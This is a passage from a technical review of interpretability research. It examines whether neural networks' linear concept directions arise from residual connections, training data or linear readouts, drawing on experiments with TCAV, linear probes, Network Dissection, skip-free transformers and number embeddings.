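These are serious problems for anyone using the vectors to explain a network's decisions. But they don't support the view that the residual stream causes networks to represent concepts as linear directions, because the methods have the same problems in residual networks.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied how concepts become mixed in a plain convolutional network with six layers. They trained it on Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four shapes with different colours and textures. They kept the architecture the same and made three versions of the data:

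| Training images | Similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| Every combination of colour, shape and texture equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| All red shapes are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as similar as two "red" vectors |

The two directions moved closer together when the concepts co-occurred more often, as the data view predicts. Since a shape can have only one colour, vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the "red" vector partly meant "not blue".

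However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training data. The example images for the "red" vector also came from the altered datasets, so in the second and third versions they would have shown only triangles. Some of the change could therefore come from the examples rather than the network. Removing combinations such as red circles also removed the corresponding classes from the readout.

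The second version also shows that a network may not use a concept that can be read from its activations. "Red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. Moving along the "red" vector also moved the activations towards "triangle", which raised the score. A positive sensitivity shows that the network responds to the vector, but another concept mixed into the vector may cause that response.

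### Captions of known reliability

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* checks TCAV scores against a known answer in an experiment with captions written onto photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The noise level p is the share of captions that the researchers replaced with random words. At p = 0, every cab had the caption "cab", and at p = 0.3, 30% of the photos had a random word instead, such as "rabbit".

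The researchers trained four networks, each with a different p, and tested them on photos without captions. A network should do well on this test only if it had learned to recognise the objects rather than read the captions. They then compared the results with TCAV scores for two kinds of concept, one defined by ordinary photos of the class and the other by captions surrounded by scrambled pixels.

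For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the TCAV scores were higher for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This was hard to see in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. When 50 people used these maps to judge whether a network relied more on the object or the caption, they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

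The match with a known answer is good evidence that concept activation vectors can track what a network uses, at least in a simple case with four networks and three classes. It is weaker evidence about the origin of concept directions, because the object concepts, such as cab and cucumber, were the classes themselves, which the readout has to separate anyway. Stripes and arms are more informative about origin because they were not classes.

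### Probes at every depth

Studies using concept activation vectors usually test a few layers at a time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout several networks and trained them to predict the same classes as the network. The smallest network recognised handwritten digits and had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no residual connections. In the trained network, the probes' error fell at almost every step from input to output.

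Before training, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, whose weights were random. The biggest improvement came from the first ReLU. Random layers can help a probe because they compute many non-linear functions of the pixels, and some weighted sum of these may separate the digits. This is how two ReLU neurons made "x equals y" readable in an earlier example. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one before crediting training with creating a direction.

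Inception v3, which sorts photos into 1,000 classes, showed the same smooth improvement with depth. Alain and Bengio had to limit each probe to 1,000 randomly chosen activations, because some layers had more than 400,000. They show the error rates only as a colour scale, so we can't compare them exactly with those of other networks. In ResNet-50, which does have residual connections, the error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. Gradual improvement with depth evidently also occurs in networks that don't add each layer's output to a running sum.

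Alain and Bengio attribute the pattern to the readout. They argue that cross-entropy pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the improvement is so regular, which they leave as an open question. Inception v3 also has an extra classifier that branches off partway through and helps train the network, so its middle layers are closer to a readout than the network's depth suggests.

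Residual connections can still affect which layers are useful. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 fully connected layers, deep enough that it should fail to train. Adding one skip connection around the first half made it trainable, but linear probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed layers.

### A direction for each layer and position

A concept can be easy to read at every layer without keeping the same direction, and this is where a residual stream might be expected to make a difference. Suppose someone adds 2 to an activation just before a ReLU:

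| Activation | After adding 2 | Change after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |

No single vector added after the ReLU has the same effect in all three cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove this more generally. Adding a fixed vector at one layer can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector at a later layer, for every input, only if the layers between them compute a linear function, plus at most a function whose output doesn't change when the first vector is added. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

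In their six-layer network, classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer they used for TCAV. They left out one early layer where shapes were harder to identify. Yet the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. To see how common such contradictions were, they calculated a consistency score, which is 1 if the results from all layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class's score and 0 if they are evenly split.

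| Network | Residual connections | Average consistency | Share of scores at or below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, Elements | No | 0.841 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | Yes | 0.868 | 14% |

The residual network was slightly more consistent, but it was also much larger and trained on different images, so its residual connections may not have contributed to the gap. ResNets also apply ReLUs to their residual stream, which can distort a direction in the way shown above. Removing or weakening the residual connections in otherwise identical image networks is a better way to measure their effect.

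A convolutional layer has separate activations for each position in the image, so a concept's vector can depend on where the concept appears. If all the example photos have stripes on the left, the resulting vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while vectors for stripes on the right often scored no better than random vectors. Architecture can thus give one concept several directions, one for each part of the image, though a linear classifier can still read each of them.

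### Counting detectors

Concept activation vectors combine many neurons, but single neurons in these networks often respond to recognisable concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted them using photos in which people had marked the areas covered by 1,197 concepts, from colours to kinds of room. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a filter applied at every position, so it produces a map of where in the photo it responds. For each unit, the researchers kept only the strongest 0.5% of its responses and compared those areas with the marked ones:

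IoU = area of overlap / total area covered by either

Suppose a unit responds to 100 pixels, a lamp covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 200 pixels, so the IoU (intersection over union) is 50/200, or 0.25. The researchers added up the areas over the whole dataset and called a unit a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same when they changed it.

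They then counted how many different concepts had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, added DenseNet, which ranked second. DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers.

ResNet's lead might seem to favour residual connections, but it also had more units in which to find detectors. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of detected concepts by the number of units, VGG came first. Other comparisons show how much the count depends on width, data and training, even among close relatives of AlexNet:

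| Change to AlexNet | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|
| Training on scenes instead of objects | More concepts detected |
| Learning to colour black-and-white photos instead of classifying | Almost no colour detectors |
| Tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units | Many more concepts detected |
| Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations | Far fewer concepts detected |

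The wider network also had a simpler output stage, so width may not explain the whole difference. Its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the original's. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

After Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on different photos to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. One of the others had switched from white dogs to waterfalls. The architecture stayed the same, so the new data and classes must account for the change in what the units detected. This fits the training-data explanation well, although changing the classes also changes which features the readout must use to tell them apart.

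### Rotating the axes

To test whether it matters that these concepts line up with individual units, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of concepts that had a unit detecting them fell by 80%.

The result rules out the idea that almost any direction in the network corresponds to a recognisable concept. It is compatible with linear representation, because a probe's weights can rotate along with the activations and give the same output. Zhou and colleagues also showed that a network can learn from the rotated activations. When they froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the rest, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

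The likely reason for the alignment is that functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately. Suppose an image provides evidence of 2 for stripes and −1 for red, where a negative number is evidence against the concept. The network could give each concept its own unit or rotate both by 45 degrees:

| Arrangement | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Stripes | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
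| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, −2.12) | (0.71, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one unit per concept, the ReLU removes the negative evidence about red without changing the evidence for stripes. After the rotation, it weakens the evidence for stripes and creates new evidence for red. Training can avoid this interference by placing concepts along the axes. Architecture therefore clearly influences where concept directions point, but this does not explain why concepts have directions.

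Batch normalisation fits this account less well. It sharply reduced the number of detectors, even though the network kept its ReLUs and its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling the activations makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, but they did not test this. Other parts of the design can evidently weaken the tendency to represent concepts in individual units.

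### The readout in a plain network

Networks can represent concepts as linear directions without an additive stream. GoogLeNet has directions for stripes and gender, the six-layer network has them for shapes, and AlexNet even has single units for many objects. Confounded examples make it uncertain what some of these vectors represent, but they can't plausibly explain all three results. For instance, researchers identified AlexNet's detectors by comparing its responses with marked areas of a photo, without training a classifier.

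The linear readout is harder to rule out. Nicolson and colleagues gave their network a class for every combination of concepts, and point out that it could reach high accuracy only by making the concepts linearly separable before the final layer. The readout's influence is less direct in GoogLeNet, which has no class for stripes. But stripes are evidence for "zebra", and a direction for stripes lets the readout's weighted sum use that evidence. A direction for "female" would similarly help the network recognize "apron" if women wore most of the aprons in its training photos.

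A concept unrelated to any class would be a better test of the data view, because the readout would not need it to classify images. The networks that learned to colour photos or solve puzzles don't separate the two explanations, since networks for such tasks usually end in a linear layer too. A better experiment would train two plain convolutional networks on the same photos, one with a linear readout and one with a non-linear readout.

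## What changes when skip connections are removed or weakened in image models

Two studies have seemingly conflicting results. Each trained versions of one network on the same images, with stronger or weaker skip (residual) connections. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) found a linear pattern in trained ResNets that disappears without skip connections. *Residual Connections Harm Abstract Feature Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that linear probes identify image classes more accurately when the skip connections are weaker.

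The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of linearity. Li and Papyan follow one image through the network and check whether its activation vectors at successive layers lie on a straight line. Zhang and colleagues take many images at one layer and measure how well a linear probe separates their classes.

### Linearity across depth and linearity of concepts

Either kind of linearity can occur without the other. Suppose a plain network has two activations per layer, and each layer rotates them by a quarter turn.

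| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Photo of a cat | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Probe weights for "dog" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The activations for both photos follow bent paths from layer to layer. A linear probe can still distinguish the photos at every layer, but each layer needs its own probe. The weights from layer 1 give no information at layer 2 and the wrong answer at layer 3.

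In the earlier example, x and y are each either +1 or −1. If every layer of a residual network adds (x, 0), the representation of a photo at (1, 1) moves to (2, 1) and then (3, 1), in equal steps along a straight line. The other three combinations also follow straight lines, but no linear probe can read whether x equals y at any of these layers.

The rotating network represents "dog" linearly at every layer, even though the direction changes from layer to layer. Shared directions across layers are useful because researchers can reuse a probe or a steering vector at several depths.

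### How the blocks of a ResNet line up

Li and Papyan take the non-linear function F in each residual block and approximate it near one image's activations h with a matrix J, the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change δ in the input:

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

The Jacobian J leaves out the skip connection, which would add the small input change δ directly to the output. A singular value decomposition breaks J into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value s. A small step along the input direction v moves the block's output s times as far along the output direction u, and the pairs with the largest s describe most of the block's response to small input changes.

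To compare blocks i and j, the method collects up to 30 of the strongest pairs of directions from block j in matrices U and V, then computes UᵀJV, where J is the Jacobian of block i. If the blocks share their main directions, the large entries of the result are on its diagonal.

Li and Papyan found this pattern in both convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and three sets of photos (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette). Before training, the blocks didn't line up at all. After training, each block's main input direction also matched its main output direction, and the strength s of the top pair in block i was close to 1/i in the later blocks.

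These properties are enough to produce equally spaced points on a line. With two classes, each block has only one main direction, and block i multiplies the activation along it by 1 + 1/i. An activation of 1 becomes 1 × 2 = 2, then 2 × 3/2 = 3, then 3 × 4/3 = 4, while the rest of the vector stays the same. This is the path from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the example above. The derivation assumes the Jacobian describes each block exactly. In a real network with 16 blocks, only about ten points are clearly visible along the line, because the early ones bunch together.

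Li and Papyan found that a network's blocks share more directions when it is trained on more classes. They trained networks on 4, 6, 8 and 10 classes from CIFAR-10, and on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The result suggests that the directions come from the linear readout, which has to separate the classes.

### Removing the skip connections

Li and Papyan tested whether skip connections cause the alignment by training two eight-block fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with skip connections and one without. In the network without them, different blocks did not share their main directions.

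They don't report how accurately either of these two networks classified images, which is a serious gap because the eight-block network without skip connections may have learned poorly. With 16 blocks and no skip connections, training failed to converge. Even with skip connections, the 16-block fully connected network reached only 58.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for a convolutional one. But poor training probably isn't the whole explanation, since in the digit experiment by Jeong and colleagues, even an accurate network without residual connections had poorly aligned layers.

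The division of a residual network into paths gives a good reason to expect this. If J₁ and J₂ stand in for two blocks and w is a readout vector, the score for a class is

w·h + w·J₁h + w·J₂h + w·J₂J₁h

The two middle terms connect each block directly to both the input and the readout, so training rewards the blocks for reading the same direction in h and writing along w. Li and Papyan prove that, for two-class problems, a simplified version of this model has an optimal solution in which all blocks share one direction. Without skip connections, only the last term remains, so block 1 can write in any form that block 2 can read.

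An engineer could shuffle the neurons in one layer of a plain network, which has no skip connections, and rearrange the weights on either side to match. The network's output would stay the same, and a new probe trained on the shuffled layer would be just as accurate. But the layer's main directions would no longer match those of its neighbours. In a residual network, skip connections add each layer's input to its output coordinate by coordinate, so the engineer would have to shuffle every layer in the same way to keep the output the same.

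Layers can still resemble one another without skip connections when the measure of similarity ignores such changes of coordinates. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared layers by checking whether they represent the same pairs of images as similar. Rotating or shuffling a layer's activations doesn't affect this score. In large ResNets, they found long runs of layers that were nearly identical by this measure, because one dominant direction of variation passes from layer to layer. The runs also appeared in wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 without residual connections. They couldn't make a useful comparison in very deep networks, which performed poorly without the connections.

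A network without residual connections can preserve the arrangement of images across many layers without preserving their coordinates. But residual connections may still help a probe in a network that has learned to rely on them. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes just before and just after each residual addition in ordinary ResNets, and concluded that the connections are important for preserving information through long runs of similar layers.

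### Letting the shortcut fade

Zhang and colleagues weaken the residual path instead of removing it. They multiply the shortcut by a factor α that gets smaller with depth:

hₗ₊₁ = αₗhₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

The factor starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to a minimum at the last layer. With three layers and factors of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the final vector is

h = 0.48e + 0.48m₁ + 0.6m₂ + m₃

where e is the embedding and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the layers' outputs. An ordinary residual stream would give all four a weight of 1. The main experiments used a vision transformer, which divides a photo into patches and treats them as tokens. It has 12 layers with two shortcuts each, so with a minimum of 0.6, the shortcuts carry less than 1% of the embedding to the end.

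The network was a masked autoencoder. It receives a photo with 75% of the patches hidden and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. An encoder turns the visible patches into activation vectors, and a decoder made of more transformer layers produces the pixels. Training uses no class labels. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to sort photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

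| Test on ImageNet-1K | Original autoencoder | Modified autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Retraining the whole network on the classes | 83.6% | 82.9% |

The nearest-neighbour test labels a photo according to the training photos with the closest activation vectors. Its much larger gain suggests that the original network already had class directions, but that other details in its activations obscured them. Suppose the first number in a vector represents class and the second brightness. Two dogs are at (1, 5) and (1, −5), and a cat is at (−1, 5). A linear probe can ignore the second number. But the first dog is 2 units from the cat and 10 from the other dog, so its nearest neighbour is the cat. If the network divides the second number by ten, the first dog is still 2 units from the cat but only 1 from the other dog.

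Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that full-strength shortcuts keep adding fine detail from early layers to later ones. Consistent with this, accuracy fell slightly when they retrained the whole network. The modified network's classes were easier to read from its frozen activations, but it wasn't a better starting point for classification in general.

### Separating the two changes

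The modified autoencoder also had a second set of skip connections, which run from every other encoder layer directly to the decoder. The original had none, so the ImageNet-1K comparison can't show how much of the gain came from fading the shortcuts. An experiment on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, separates the two changes:

| Shortcuts within the encoder | Skips from encoder to decoder | Linear probe |
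|---|---|---|
| Full strength | Yes | 76.5% |
| Fading to 0.6 | Yes | 83.6% |
| Fading to 0.6 | No | 61.5% |

Fading the shortcuts raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points when the encoder-decoder skips were in place, but produced much worse results without them. Without those skips, the last encoder layer has to supply all the detail the decoder needs to reconstruct the pixels, which conflicts with representing only the broad content of the photo.

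These figures don't show how the encoder-decoder skips would affect a network with full-strength shortcuts, but there is some reason to think they would help. *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (2026) examines diffusion transformers, which learn to remove noise from images. It attributes their weak representations to the lack of similar long-range skips, and tests this by training two models from scratch that differ only in those skips.

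Further experiments by Zhang and colleagues strengthen the case that fading itself matters. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.5% to 79.8% as the minimum factor fell to 0.8, and peaked at 83.6% when it was 0.6. At 0.4 or below, training became unstable. Multiplying each layer's new output by √0.5 (about 0.71) while leaving the shortcut unchanged had almost no effect (76.9%), but multiplying both by √0.5 raised accuracy to 82.6%. In that version, the shortcut and the new output have equal weights within a layer, but contributions from early layers still fade as they pass through later ones. The gain therefore seems to come from this gradual fading.

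Fading also helped in diffusion models that had encoder-decoder skips throughout. On ImageNet-100, probe accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.1%.

This is evidence against the idea that a stronger additive path makes concepts more linear. Addition may still be necessary, since the final vector is still a weighted sum of the layers' outputs. Networks with full-strength shortcuts can also do well with linear probes. Zhang and colleagues list a probe accuracy of 78.2% on ImageNet-1K for a vision transformer of the same size with ordinary residual connections, trained with DINO, a method that teaches a network to produce matching outputs for different versions of the same photo. DINO also alters the colours of its training photos, so the training objective isn't the only difference, but the comparison shows that the training method can matter more than the strength of the shortcuts.

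### Vision transformers with no skip connections

In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) removed every skip connection from vision transformers and still trained them to competitive accuracy. This addresses the main weakness of Li and Papyan's comparison, but Ji and colleagues didn't measure whether the layers' Jacobians align.

The difficulty lies in how attention behaves at the start of training. It normally spreads almost evenly over all the patches, so each patch receives nearly the same average. A skip connection preserves the differences between patches, but without one they soon disappear. Ji and colleagues choose starting weights that encourage each patch to attend mainly to itself, and that pass its vector through a random rotation with a fixed change of scale. The attention layers thus begin somewhat like the rotating network in the earlier example. They also tried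 two optimisers, AdamW and the more elaborate SOAP. Accuracy on ImageNet-1K was as follows:

| Vision transformer | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without skip connections | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without skip connections, new starting weights | 78.1% | 80.8% |

These networks have a linear readout for the classes, so their accuracy is weak evidence about why concepts are linear. In a second, more useful experiment, Ji and colleagues trained smaller vision transformers without labels, using DINO, and then used linear probes to identify what each part of a photo shows. The scores below are the average percentage overlap between the predicted and correct areas for networks trained with AdamW for 300 passes through the data.

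| Photos | One layer, with skips | One layer, no skips | Several layers, with skips | Several layers, no skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2012 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.4 |
| COCO-Stuff | 24.6 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| ADE20K | 23.7 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.3 |

Linear probes worked about as well or better without skip connections, except for single layers on ADE20K, which contains more complex scenes. With SOAP, however, networks with skip connections did better on all three datasets when the probe used several layers after the same amount of training. If concept directions depended on skip connections, the architecture view would predict that removing them makes concepts unreadable, but this didn't happen in any of these comparisons.

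Removing skip connections may also change how large individual activations become. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with skip connections develop some unusually large activations during training. Transformers without skip connections can avoid this if they use particular starting weights and a different type of optimiser, so the connections aren't solely responsible. The paper also describes a trade-off between accuracy and ease of compression, which suggests that removing the connections still has a drawback.

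### Class labels and linear heads

These experiments used probes only for class labels, either for a whole photo or for its parts, and not for attributes such as "striped" or continuous quantities such as size. The researchers also didn't steer the networks by adding concept directions. Steering may depend more on skip connections than probing does, because skip connections carry an added vector forward.

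All the networks process images, so the results may not apply to text. Adding residual connections to recurrent networks is a separate way to test the effect on sequences.

The class directions in the supervised networks may come from their linear readout. The masked autoencoder is more informative because it trains without class labels, and several non-linear decoder layers separate its encoder from the pixels. Before Zhang and colleagues changed anything, a linear probe could still classify images from the encoder's output with 67.8% accuracy. A readout trained to separate those classes can't be the reason. The training data explains this result more easily, since photos of the same kind of object share many visual patterns that help to fill in missing patches. But the decoder reads the encoder's output through matrices, so the experiment doesn't rule out some influence from linear reading.

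## Recurrent networks and the number experiments

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network in which gates control how much of the old state carries over to the next step. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer LSTM on text with and without residual connections between its layers. A linear probe could distinguish even from odd numbers by their embeddings with about 92% accuracy when the network had residual connections, but not when it lacked them.

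The LSTM was one of several language models trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Most had about 320 million parameters. Llama 3's tokenizer gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each number has its own 1,024-entry embedding. The researchers probed these embeddings for n modulo T, the remainder after dividing n by T. For T = 2, the remainder shows whether n is even or odd, and for T = 10 it is n's last digit.

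### Fourier spikes

Several earlier studies took a periodic pattern in number embeddings as evidence that a model had learned remainders. To find such a pattern, researchers put the embeddings in numerical order and calculate how strongly they vary at each period:

power at period T = (1/N) · |sum over n of e(n) · exp(−2πi·n/T)|²

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, and N is the number of embeddings. For T = 2, the exponential alternates between 1 and −1, so the sum adds the embeddings of even numbers and subtracts those of odd numbers. A Fourier spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

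Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers, Mamba and GloVe. A list of how often each number appears in the training text has the same spikes, probably because writers favour round numbers.

But a spike does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder. The paper demonstrates this with a one-dimensional embedding,

e(n) = A·r + B·m

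where r is the remainder and m is how many whole times T goes into n. For example, let T = 2 and A = 1:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| e(n) with B = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In both rows, the odd numbers' embeddings add up to 4 more than the even numbers', so the power at period 2 is 4²/8 = 2. When B is 0.1, a threshold at 0.65 separates odd from even. When B is 1.5, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best threshold classifies only five of the eight correctly. Period 2 is still a peak, because the power at the nearest other period is 1.3. With 1,000 numbers arranged like this, no threshold could classify more than 501 correctly.

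A probe can't separate the remainders perfectly without some power at period T, because groups with the same average overlap in every direction. But no amount of power is enough by itself, because separation depends on how far apart the groups are compared with the spread inside each one. In the table, the variance between groups is 20 times the variance within them when B is 0.1, but only 0.09 times when B is 1.5.

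Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can search for the direction with the best ratio. The LSTM without residual connections had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio was about one hundredth of the transformer's.

### Adding residual connections to an LSTM

A thousand points in 1,024 dimensions can almost always be separated by a linear probe, however arbitrary the labels. The useful question is whether a rule learned from some numbers also works on others, so the researchers tested each probe on numbers they had left out of its training. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

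κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

An accuracy of 55% on last digits, for example, gives a kappa of 0.5, or 50%. Zero is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Model | Kappa at T = 2 | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | near 0 | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent network whose update is linear in its state. Like the transformer, it normally has residual connections. An LSTM with four layers instead of 12 also stayed at chance, so depth alone doesn't explain the failure. Adding residual connections also made the variation within groups more even across directions, reducing the ratio of its largest to smallest values from 8,569 to 1,048.

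This is the best evidence so far that residual connections can make a concept linearly readable in a language model, but it is less clear how they do it. They may have made linear the information that the plain LSTM stored in another form, or they may have helped the LSTM learn the information in the first place. The plain LSTM's pattern of spikes closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies, so Fu and colleagues suggested that its embeddings contained little about numbers beyond their frequency. This favours the second explanation, but Fu and colleagues don't report how well either LSTM predicted text, which would help to settle the question.

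A direct route from the embedding to the readout could account for much of the gain. It lets a network score the next token from the current token alone, as in the transformers that Elhage and colleagues analysed. In a related experiment, a transformer given only one preceding token reached a kappa of 41% at T = 10, about the same as the residual LSTM.

Residual connections are not necessary for a probe to read remainders. Word2vec has no layers to connect, yet its embeddings reached 29% at T = 10 after training on the same text. A table of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero reached 27%. Both methods did better than the plain LSTM, though neither has any depth.

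Its failure also shows that a linear readout is not sufficient. All four networks in the table use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, so the vectors the researchers probed are also used to score each number as the next token. Theories about the readout explain how training turns distinctions between tokens into directions, but a network first has to learn those distinctions.

### Changing the text

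To test the role of the data, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer the same and removed different kinds of information from its training:

| Change | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Each stretch of text contains at most eight numbers | 77% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most two numbers per stretch | 53% |
| Context limited to eight tokens | 52% |
| Context limited to four tokens | 47% |
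| Only one number per stretch | 45% |
| Context limited to two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29% |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | near 0 |

The researchers limited how many numbers appeared together by blocking attention between stretches of text, without changing the text. In the swapped version, the numbers still followed one another in realistic sequences but no longer matched the words around them.

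The spikes were nearly identical in every version. They depend only on how often each number appears, whereas readable remainders depend on which words and numbers appear together. The word "minutes", for example, probably follows 15 and 30 more often than 17. Co-occurrence also determines the shape of the calendar in the theory based on translation symmetry. But the number experiments show that a periodic pattern alone isn't evidence of co-occurrence, because number frequencies can produce one by themselves.

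The transformer could still learn something about last digits from words alone, or from other numbers without the right words, so no single kind of evidence was essential. Similarly, the circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues erased the months' own co-occurrences.

Differences between remainders also support the data view. In the original transformer, kappa was 96% for T = 2 and 64% for T = 5, but only 35% for T = 4 and near zero for T = 3, 7 and 9. The architecture was the same in each case, so it can't explain the differences. Larger pretrained models often did better on the harder remainders. Kappa was 99% at T = 3 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and 84% at T = 7 in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Their training data also differed, so size may not be the only reason.

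### Optimisers and addition

Changing the optimiser made a smaller but noticeable difference. The researchers compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with Muon, a newer method for updating weight matrices. Kappa at T = 10 was as follows:

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% | 72% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 70% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 80% |

Neither optimiser was better for every architecture, and the spikes looked much the same with both. AdamW updated the embeddings even in the Muon runs, so the difference between the optimisers' results must come from how the rest of the network trained, which affects the error signals that reach the embeddings.

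Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. To add 457 and 843, the model must output 300 as the last group and carry 1. Each output group is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Probes recovered remainders for T = 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either optimiser.

When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance. The model could treat the task as addition modulo 1,000, addition modulo 1,111 or ordinary addition, because the examples would be the same in each case. The spikes varied with the optimiser and the random seed, much as linear structure varied between seeds in the experiment with a non-linear readout. These transformers had both a residual stream and a linear readout, so the two together don't guarantee that a given concept becomes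 linear; the task also has to make the concept useful.

The number base affected which remainders probes could read. Training on base-15 addition made remainders readable for T = 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, probes found no readable remainders. The researchers' explanation is that a network can split addition modulo 10 into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but 16 has no such pair of factors.

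The experiments support part of each view. Data supply the periodic signal and the co-occurrences that distinguish one remainder from another, while architecture and optimiser determine how much of that information a linear probe can read. But this evidence comes from a single family of concepts, and the controlled comparisons cover only token embeddings, not the middle layers where directions are usually clearest. The researchers did probe the middle layers of seven pretrained models for numbers up to 999,999. At T = 1,000, kappa was between 88% and 99% in both transformers and Mamba models. All seven have residual connections, so the results can't show whether those connections are needed in the middle layers.

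### Storing a sequence by size

Some recurrent networks learn a task well without making the important information linearly readable. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), simpler relatives of the LSTM, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. The network's state at the end of the input has to store the whole sequence. As the network repeats the sequence, it receives each token it produces as its next input.

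Small GRUs stored a token in the same direction whatever its position, but with a smaller magnitude the later it came in the sequence. The researchers called this an onion representation because the network retrieves the sequence one layer at a time. They also built a simplified version in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before.

Suppose there are only two tokens, a and b, which contribute +1 and −1. The sequence "aba" becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. All eight sequences of three tokens get different values:

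| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

The sign gives the first token, because the later tokens contribute too little to outweigh the first. To decode 0.76, the network outputs a and subtracts 1, which leaves −0.24. Because this is negative, the network outputs b and adds 0.4. That leaves a positive 0.16, so the last token is a.

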